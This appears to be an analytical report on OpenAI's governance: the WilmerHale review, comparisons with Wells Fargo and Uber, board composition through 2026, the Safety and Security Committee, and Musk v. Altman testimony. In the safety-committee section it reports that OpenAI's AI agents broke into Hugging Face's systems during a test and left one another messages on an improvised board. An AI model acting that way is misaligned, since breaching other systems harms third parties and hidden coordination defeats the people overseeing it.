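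These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to write nothing down. WilmerHale could have written a privileged report for directors only, with the witnesses' names in a separate annex. That would have created some legal risk, which the committee apparently preferred to avoid, accepting that future directors would know less. It may have thought this reasonable for a company that expected lawsuits, but the litigation risk fell mainly on OpenAI and its management, while the directors who lost information were responsible for overseeing them.

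Section 220 of Delaware's corporate code lets stockholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose. Farrow suggests that OpenAI's shareholders could use it to request the documents behind the review once the company is listed. They may find little, because the people who held the briefings left no report, privilege may cover the lawyers' notes, and the review belonged to the nonprofit's board rather than to the for-profit company in which investors hold shares. Farrow favours a stricter remedy, a law requiring companies to keep written public records of such internal investigations.

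### The review in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give him documents about Altman's dismissal, which the judge considered relevant to the claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust. The order gave Musk a way to get at the facts underlying the review, despite the secrecy around it.

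On 24 February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep the review from the jury. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that he argued OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of the conclusions while limiting his side's ability to examine the investigation's scope and independence. He also argued that jurors might trust a prominent law firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts. Musk had an interest in excluding findings that helped the defendants, but his point about fairness still holds because lawyers cannot cross-examine a summary.

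Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly agreed with him on 25 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but barred defence witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that OpenAI could not strengthen its case by referring to the scope or nature of the investigation, because the court would then have to hold "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She saw no basis for admitting the press release, board resolutions connected with the review, emails about the media coverage, or a social media post by Murati.

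OpenAI had relied on WilmerHale's name and the scale of its work when it asked the public to accept Altman's return, but the judge would not let it make the same appeal to a jury. She did not rule that the investigation was biased or that its findings were wrong. The court wanted witnesses whom both sides could question, and it heard from several of the people involved in the dismissal.

### How other boards handled publication

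Companies often keep investigations confidential, so OpenAI could say that it followed normal practice. As counterexamples, Farrow notes that WilmerHale also investigated Enron and WorldCom, and that hundreds of pages of findings became public in both cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which was a growing private company whose chief executive had just returned. Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had gone bankrupt after accounting scandals and had already lost the chief executives who ran them during those scandals.

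Wells Fargo, a large American bank, makes a better test because it was still in business and faced lawsuits. In 2016 it emerged that its employees had opened accounts for customers without permission. The bank's independent directors began an investigation that September, overseen by a committee of four directors and assisted by the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The directors published the whole 110-page report on 10 April 2017.

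The board also acted on its findings, reclaiming a further $28 million in pay from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division responsible. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that this brought the total of its actions on executives' pay to more than $180 million. The directors published their findings even though Wells Fargo also faced the litigation risk that might explain OpenAI's silence.

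Wells Fargo published the report of its directors' investigation, but the investigation was not independent. A California State Assembly background paper shows that the investigating committee included the chair and vice-chair of the board, which had overseen the bank during at least part of the scandal. The report appeared two weeks before shareholders voted on the directors, and Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on such votes, opposed all four committee members. A critic called the report an in-house analysis, independent only in name, in *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017).

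The choice of Shearman & Sterling was also open to question, because the firm was defending Wells Fargo's directors in a shareholder lawsuit over the same scandal. The report did not disclose this. Lawyers for David Julian, the bank's former chief auditor, later told a court that if the term "conflict of interest" had any meaning, it described the board report, according to American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*. Julian had his own reasons to attack the report, since others could use it against him. But his lawyers could compare its 110 pages with other evidence, while a critic of the WilmerHale review has only a few paragraphs, none of which describes a specific act by Altman.

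In 2017 Uber published the recommendations of an outside investigation but kept the findings confidential. In February of that year Susan Fowler, a former engineer at the ride-hailing company, had written publicly about sexual harassment there and about managers who had ignored her complaints. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, both of the law firm Covington & Burling, to investigate. The board adopted all their recommendations and published them on 13 June. The first was to review the responsibilities of the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and give some of them to other people. Another was to appoint an independent chair of the board. Kalanick announced a leave of absence on the day of publication and resigned about a week later, under pressure from major investors.

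| | OpenAI, 2023–24 | Wells Fargo, 2016–17 | Uber, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The dismissal of Altman, and complaints about management and governance | Improper sales practices and their causes | Harassment, discrimination and retaliation, and the company's policies on them |
| Law firm | WilmerHale, supervised by two new directors | Shearman & Sterling, supervised by four sitting directors | Covington & Burling |
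| Publication | A short summary; the firm briefed the committee orally | The full 110-page report | The recommendations, without the findings |
| Consequences for leaders | Altman and Brockman stayed, and Altman regained his board seat | More than $180 million in actions on executives' pay | Kalanick took leave, then resigned under investor pressure |

The different outcomes do not prove that publication causes accountability. Stumpf had already left Wells Fargo when the report appeared, so the directors were criticizing people who no longer had power over them. At Uber, the investors who forced Kalanick out had grievances besides the harassment. WilmerHale may have found less serious misconduct than Shearman & Sterling or Covington did.

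Uber's approach would still have suited OpenAI. Recommendations reveal little of what witnesses said in confidence, and outsiders can later check whether a company has carried them out. If WilmerHale had advised that the chief executive disclose his outside interests to the board in writing, for example, OpenAI could have published that advice without accusing Altman of concealing any. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff, which would both address complaints that had reached the old board. But it did not disclose whether WilmerHale had recommended these measures, or whether the firm had proposed other changes that the board rejected.

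## Rebuilding OpenAI's board, 2024 to 2026

The settlement of November 2023 left OpenAI with three directors, Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who promised to recruit more. By late October 2026 ten people had joined them and two had left, so the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, had eleven directors. They were responsible for holding OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the Foundation controls, to the charity's mission, but nine of them also sat on the company's board.

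### Thirteen directors in three years

On 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI published its summary of the WilmerHale review, Sam Altman regained his seat on OpenAI's board and the board elected three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The three had experience of large organisations and regulators, but none came from AI research. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined in June. In August, OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the safety and robustness of AI models (OpenAI, 2024). He was the first machine-learning researcher on the board since Ilya Sutskever left it.

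Summers resigned on 19 November 2025. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) describes the resignation as part of his withdrawal from public roles after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Of the three directors who declared full confidence in Altman after the WilmerHale review, only Taylor and D'Angelo remain on the board.

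Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined OpenAI's board on 21 July 2026, as the company moved toward a possible stock market listing, according to Quartz (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

Seven weeks later, on 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation only and may observe the company's board but not vote on it.

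The table covers everyone who has served since the settlement. An empty cell under business ties does not mean that a director has none.

| Director | Term | Background | Reported ties to OpenAI's business or to Altman | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Since before November 2023 | Chief executive of Quora | Holds shares in Cerebras, a chip supplier to OpenAI | Both |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Since November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Runs Sierra, an OpenAI "Frontier Partner"; Altman proposed him in 2023 | Both |
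| Larry Summers | November 2023 to 19 November 2025 | Former US Treasury secretary | Altman proposed him in 2023 | Both, after the October 2025 restructuring |
| Sam Altman | Until 17 November 2023, and again since 8 March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Holds more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Since 8 March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | | Both |
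| Nicole Seligman | Since 8 March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | | Both |
| Fidji Simo | 8 March 2024 to 2025 or earlier | Then chief executive of Instacart | Later a senior executive at OpenAI | Nonprofit |
| Paul Nakasone | Since June 2024 | Former head of the National Security Agency | | Both |
| Zico Kolter | Since 8 August 2024 | Professor of machine learning | | Foundation only; observer at the company |
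| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Since 2025 or earlier | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, senior managing director at BlackRock | | Both |
| David Vélez | Since 21 July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | His bank is an OpenAI customer | Both |
| Robin Vince | Since 21 July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY | His bank is an OpenAI customer | Both |
| Paul Christiano | Since 9 September 2026 | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | OpenAI employee, 2017 to 2021 | Foundation only; observer at the company |

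OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the eight Foundation directors who served before July 2026. Vélez, Vince and Christiano bring the total to eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment critics published a year after the restructuring, gives the same number.

A director described as "independent" who might want a job at the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive. Simo joined the board to help oversee Altman and later worked for him. By late 2025, The Information, a technology news site, no longer listed her as a director. India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* includes her among the senior leaders who left OpenAI or became advisers in 2026.

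### Who can appoint and dismiss the directors

The Foundation's sitting directors elect new ones, as they did in March 2024. They also control the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the conditions OpenAI accepted for its restructuring, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors while it holds a special class of shares. It also gives the Foundation power to remove them but does not call that power "sole", so other shareholders may have some say in removals. Only the Foundation's board can give up the special shares.

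On paper, this makes the board independent of Altman. He has one vote of eleven at the Foundation and one of nine at the company, and he cannot dismiss directors, as a founder with most of the voting shares could. If every company director attends a meeting, five votes can dismiss him as chief executive. If there aren't five votes to do so, the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors. Kolter and Christiano can vote on that replacement, though they cannot vote directly on Altman's job. Replacing the directors would take six of the Foundation board's eleven votes if the bylaws still require a majority of the whole board, as they did in 2023.

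A board that elects its own members tends to preserve whatever influence was there at the start. Altman proposed Taylor and Summers during the 2023 negotiations. Those two and D'Angelo then elected the March 2024 group, and six of the eleven current directors joined after Altman had regained his seat. When the Foundation announced the three appointments of 2026, it did not disclose who had proposed the candidates or whether Altman had voted on them. He may have had little to do with some of these choices. A published account of each search would easily settle the question without revealing anything a competitor could use.

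OpenAI calls every director except Altman independent. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board itself decides whether a relationship is compromising. OpenAI has not published the standard the board applied, which outsiders would need in order to challenge the label.

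### What became of the March 2024 reforms

On the day Altman returned, OpenAI announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees, including a Mission & Strategy committee. The announcement described each reform in a line and did not include the text of the guidelines or the policy.

The conflict-of-interest policy matters most, because Altman's outside interests were among the old board's complaints. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the October 2025 agreement, while Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. Altman also holds a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company, and OpenAI has discussed buying power from it. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing, which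 may be too strong. A company can lawfully buy from a business its director part-owns if he discloses the interest and disinterested colleagues approve the deal on fair terms. Whether that happened here depends on who voted, which is not public, and on what the policy requires. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details.

The October 2025 agreement built on some of the reforms. The company now needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its governance guidelines. Members of the Mission & Strategy committee, whom the agreement does not name, must be available to the California attorney general's office twice a year. The company must also have three committees made up only of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. These could limit Altman's influence considerably,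 because the pay committee would normally decide what he earns and the nominations committee would normally decide who joins the board. Eleven months later, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the three committees existed and no public record of their members.

The public can read the attorney general's agreement and the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles the company has promised to follow, but not the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its rights over the company or the agreement under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and other resources.

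In April 2025 OpenAI also convened a Nonprofit Commission to gather outside views on how its philanthropy could address long-term problems. The commission could only make recommendations, and its remit did not include control of the company. Neither the March 2024 reforms nor the October 2025 agreement provides for a standing body of outsiders, such as a "Mission Advisory Council", to advise the directors on the mission.

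### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Taylor chaired it, and Altman was one of the directors who led it. Because Altman was also chief executive, the committee could advise him on safety but could hardly oversee him. When Nakasone joined the board that June, Peters reported in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board* that Nakasone would also join the committee. Altman left the committee later that year, and Kolter became chair. On 15 September 2024 the board adopted a resolution that set out the committee's authority.

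The committee had four members in November 2025: Kolter, Nakasone and two other directors. Christiano's arrival makes five, unless someone has left.

The 2024 resolution, as quoted in the California Attorney General's agreement, covers "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model's measured risk is below OpenAI's own limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company effectively gives the committee a right of approval. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they are given.

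For a long time, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever used these powers. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Testifying under oath on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model, and that there had been no pushback.

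This is the best available evidence that someone at OpenAI can slow a release for safety reasons. Kolter did not work for management, he could have faced penalties for lying, and his account was specific enough for a colleague to contradict. But the public still does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. The absence of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive. There is no publicly known case in which it blocked a model permanently or reversed a decision that management wanted to keep.

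A power to stop releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because the agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests. But the committee's remit also covers development, and it could have asked how OpenAI isolated and monitored these systems. According to Not For Private Gain, agents had been leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board since May, and on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. The group could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. If the committee knew about the earlier failures, it will be overseeing an inquiry into events in which it had a part; otherwise, the inquiry should examine why the information did not reach it.

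Drawing on TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* on 11 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety.

The committee may also have too few staff. Its members are part-time directors, and checking the safety of a frontier model takes people who can read test results, question engineers and run experiments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. When Musk's trial turned to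 whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the researchers work at the company, but this is an odd way for the chair to describe a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

### Two of eleven

Critics complain, correctly, that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. That is better than the one of ten before Christiano's appointment, but the number of shared directors rose in 2026, from seven to nine. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that an existing director would give up a company seat. Instead, it recruited someone new, and everyone on the company's board stayed.

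OpenAI argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some legal force on safety, because the nine shared directors must put the mission first there on either board. It is weaker on money and control, where the Foundation can want something that goes strongly against the company's interests.

Under the October 2025 agreement, the company must supply, free of charge, what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two cannot agree, the Foundation's board decides. For example, if the safety committee asked for twenty engineers and a large amount of computing power to monitor internal tests, and the company offered five engineers, the Foundation's board would settle the dispute. Nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company that would have to pay.

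The table shows how many votes would remain if directors with a conflict stood aside. The default quorum is six directors at the Foundation and five at the company.

| Who stands aside | Votes left at the Foundation (six needed for a meeting) | Votes left at the company (five needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 9 |
| Altman | 10 | 8 |
| Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez and Vince, who have reported business ties | 6 | 4 |
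| All nine shared directors | 2 | 0 |

If all nine left the room, Kolter and Christiano would be too few for a quorum. If some of the nine stayed to make a quorum but abstained, two votes would still not be a majority of those present. The company would have no directors to argue its side, and its executives would have to handle the matter.

The board could get round this by delegating the decision to Kolter and Christiano as a special committee. When most directors have a conflict, such a committee needs at least two disinterested members. The Foundation had too few unshared directors to form one until Christiano's appointment in September 2026, and this is the most concrete change the appointment made. The arrangement would still be fragile, because the nine would have to create the committee and define its task, and a disagreement between its two members would deadlock it. In this example,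 both members would also be ruling on a request from their own safety committee.

The October 2025 agreement has no rule on when the shared directors must recuse themselves or how many directors must remain if they do. It does require the shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. OpenAI's bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy may contain recusal rules. If they do not, all eleven directors will probably vote, and the nine shared directors, if they agree, can outvote the other two.

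### Expertise, loyalty and business ties

The current board is more experienced than the one that dismissed Altman. Nakasone commanded US military cyber operations, Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, and Seligman ran legal affairs at a multinational company. They would probably not dismiss a chief executive without first preparing an explanation for staff and investors. The board also has specialist committees and two members, Kolter and Christiano, who can judge technical safety claims for themselves.

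Christiano is hard to describe as an ally of management. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that AI could cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing makes that plausible, but a critic appointed to improve a company's image can still ask awkward questions.

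OpenAI's experts, Kolter and Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. This makes them freer of the company's commercial interests than their colleagues, but it also means they have no vote on the board that decides the company's budget, contracts and chief executive.

The charge that Altman filled the board with allies began with its first new members. *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*, a Gizmodo article, described them as "big fans of Altman". The charge has some support in the cases of Taylor and Summers, since Altman proposed both and they later endorsed his return. There is much less evidence for it in the cases of later appointees. No published message shows him choosing Kolter, Nakasone or Christiano, and serving alongside a chief executive does not make a director loyal to him.

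The evidence of commercial ties is stronger. Not For Private Gain says that a majority of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business, for example by running companies that are significant customers or by holding interests in the sector. A director whose bank relies on OpenAI's models, or whose shares gain from its contracts, need not be loyal to Altman. That director could well vote to dismiss a chief executive who was damaging the business, as Uber's investors pushed out Travis Kalanick, but would find it harder to support a long and expensive delay to a profitable model. The Foundation kept control of the company to make that kind of decision.

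## Musk v. Altman: what a trial brought out

In spring 2026, people involved in Sam Altman's dismissal testified about it under oath, which the witnesses in WilmerHale's review did not have to do. They testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its competitor, had brought over the company's change from a charity into a business. Musk lost because he had sued too late. The court did not decide whether Altman had misled his board, which was never one of Musk's claims. But the trial produced the first public accounts of the dispute that opposing lawyers could test in cross-examination.

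### The claims and the verdict

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that the recipient had to use them for a particular charitable purpose. He said Altman and Greg Brockman breached this trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-making company. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept gains that were not fairly theirs, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out these claims in the January 2026 decision that sent the case to trial, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

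Musk withdrew his fraud claims on 24 April, days before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Those claims could have required the jury to decide whether Altman and Brockman had deceived him. Without the claims, the two men's honesty mattered mainly when the jury decided how far to believe their testimony.

Musk wanted the federal judge to return OpenAI to nonprofit status, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and order more than $130 billion to be paid to the nonprofit. If he had won, the judge could have removed Altman as chief executive, which the board had failed to do in 2023.

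The trial lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge made the final decision. On 18 May they took less than two hours to answer the first question on the verdict form and find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge was hearing evidence about remedies when the clerk interrupted with the news. She accepted the verdict that day.

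Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives August 2021 as the cut-off for this claim and later dates for the other two. Musk argued that the breach was completed, or that he learned of it, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that he stopped making direct donations in 2017 and that it created its for-profit arm in 2019.

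The documents gave the jury good reason to side with OpenAI. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But the judge had seen no evidence that Altman told him the size of the profit cap, which was more than $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk's outline knowledge of the new structure was apparently enough to start the time limit for suing.

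### What the court has not decided

The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". He was partly right, because the jurors must have rejected Musk's account of when the harm occurred or when he learned of it. But they made no finding on whether OpenAI had stayed faithful to its mission. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the time limit a technical defence and said the evidence on the trust claim was strong, but the jury did not endorse his view either.

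Musk promised to appeal. On 19 May his side asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims she had decided, because he normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. As of 10 August 2026, she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's legal article *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. xAI has gone to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

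An appeal over the time limit would be difficult. The judge formally adopted the verdict on 20 May, and Bloomberg Government quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The law professor Shari Diamond says in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (Poritz, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, although a jury lends an outcome legitimacy. Even if Musk won on appeal, he would still have to prove that a trust existed. Shubha Ghosh, another law professor, thinks it is unclear whether a court will ever reach the substance of the case (Syracuse University College of Law, *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*).

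### What witnesses said about the dismissal

Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, testified on 11 May. He said he had gathered evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", which included "undermining and pitting executives against one another". Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that this took him about a year. Gold and Delouya's CNN report, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, says only that it took months. Sutskever had also talked with Mira Murati about removing Altman.

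Sutskever also said he had prepared his main document because the board asked for it. In an earlier deposition (sworn questioning outside court), he said it was 52 pages long, fewer than the roughly seventy pages the New Yorker reported.

Three days after the dismissal, Sutskever signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* reports that in his testimony he called his signature a "Hail Mary" to save the company from being "destroyed". He had changed his mind about the dismissal because of its consequences, but he repeated his accusations about Altman's conduct under oath, which suggests that he had not withdrawn them by signing the letter.

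Sutskever has interests on both sides. He runs a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence, but also holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and a damaging verdict could have reduced its value. Not all of his testimony helped Musk. When asked whether he had promised that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit, he answered, "I made no such promise." This makes his criticism of Altman harder to attribute to loyalty to Musk.

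In a video deposition that the court heard on 6 May, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI's lawyers gave that advice with a few records, though Altman may have misunderstood what they told him. Murati also runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab.

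The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also gave depositions, which covered how the board learned late of ChatGPT's release. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed questions about a 2024 article in The Economist that criticised Altman, because Toner and McCauley had written it. It excluded the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted a Wall Street Journal account of Altman's dismissal, because the article was hearsay and its author was not a witness.

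Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo asked him whether he was "completely trustworthy" and cited the directors' accusations that he was dishonest and had created a toxic culture of lying. Gold and Delouya report that Altman mostly asked Molo to direct him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. A witness has good reason to ask for the exact words when an opposing lawyer paraphrases testimony. It is harder to believe that Altman was unaware of accusations that two former directors had published in The Economist two years earlier. He also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

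The lawsuit also made private documents public. In February 2022, 21 months before the nonprofit's board dismissed him, Altman told Microsoft about plans to restructure OpenAI. One stated objective was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control". A chief executive may legitimately explore a change of structure, but the directors who supervised him had good reason to want to know that he was discussing the end of their authority with OpenAI's main investor.

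Brockman's personal notes from 2017, when Musk was still a director, concern an earlier dispute over whether OpenAI should become a business. In September he asked himself what would "take me to $1B". In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, he wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a kind of for-profit company). He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The notes are evidence of what Brockman was thinking, but they do not prove that he had already decided to deceive Musk. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until 2019, and Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla.

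### The testimony beside WilmerHale's summary

The table compares the findings OpenAI published in March 2024 with witnesses' claims and internal documents from the lawsuit. The court made no finding on any of these points.

| WilmerHale's finding | Evidence from the lawsuit | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust led to the dismissal | Sutskever accused Altman of persistent lying, and Murati gave an example | They agree, but the summary omits the alleged cause |
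| The old board's statement that Altman was not consistently candid gave its real reasons | The board had asked Sutskever for a document on Altman's honesty | They agree |
| The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security | Murati said Altman made a false statement about a safety review; Sutskever said his conduct did not help to create safe AI | They conflict, unless "product safety" has a narrow meaning |
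| The board acted on a short timetable and without a full inquiry | Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year | The testimony adds a longer history but does not refute the criticism |
| The board did not expect the dismissal to destabilise OpenAI | The remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic afterwards | They are consistent |
| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | Former directors and executives described his conduct, but the court did not judge it | The question remains open |

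The agreement on trust and candour is weaker support than it looks, because WilmerHale and Musk's lawyers relied on many of the same people. But it does make a hidden reason for Altman's dismissal, such as financial misconduct, less likely, because Musk's lawyers had every incentive to find one and raise it at the trial.

The testimony conflicts with the summary most on safety. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, said under oath that Altman's conduct was not conducive to the creation of safe AI. WilmerHale may have meant only that no particular product had alarmed the directors. Murati's example does not fit easily with that reading, since it concerns a safety check before the release of a particular model. The published finding was misleading if she had told the directors about it before they voted, but it could still be accurate about their motives if she had not.

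The testimony about Sutskever's long preparation shows that the directors did not act on impulse, but WilmerHale's criticism of the board's haste still holds. A director who spends months collecting documents against a chief executive can build a strong case and still overlook an innocent explanation, because the chief executive has no chance to offer one.

According to Reuters, the remaining directors met Anthropic about a proposed merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. These talks do not appear among WilmerHale's findings. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the proposal. He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know that Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman and his colleagues. These details support the view that the board had no workable plan for the days after the dismissal, and they help explain why some employees believed the directors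 were willing to let OpenAI disappear as an independent company.

### Who can sue over a charity

Musk's case reached trial because the judge accepted that he had standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Most people who care about how a charity behaves do not have standing to sue over it.

California once let only its attorney general enforce charitable trusts. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's Supreme Court held that people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees, could sue as well. The attorney general cannot pursue every abuse, and the court saw no reason to stop a few well-placed people from helping. It still wanted to protect charities from harassment by members of the public.

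Donors can have such an interest if they gave money for a specific purpose. In a 2005 case, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on condition that the money would go to another medical school if the university broke the terms. A California court let the donor sue, even though the attorney general could also have sued. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, also gives standing to the settlor, the person who creates a trust. Gonzalez Rogers relied on this modern view when she allowed Musk to proceed.

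In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk was not a settlor because he had not made the cash donations on which his claim rested. Much of the money had gone through an intermediary charity or through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsor owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge rejected this argument, although she found the evidence about the terms of his gifts unclear.

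Fortune (2025) explained after an earlier ruling that Musk had standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring only if his donations had created a trust, which was one of the main questions for trial. The jury did not reach that question, so no court has finally established that a trust existed.

The judge noted that Musk had left OpenAI years before, so he could not sue as a director and had to rely on his interest in its assets. By the same reasoning, Toner and McCauley probably lost their best route to court when they left the board in November 2023. Employees are in no better position to sue. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk's case with a friend-of-the-court brief. Such a brief lets outsiders present an argument but does not entitle them to documents or let them question witnesses.

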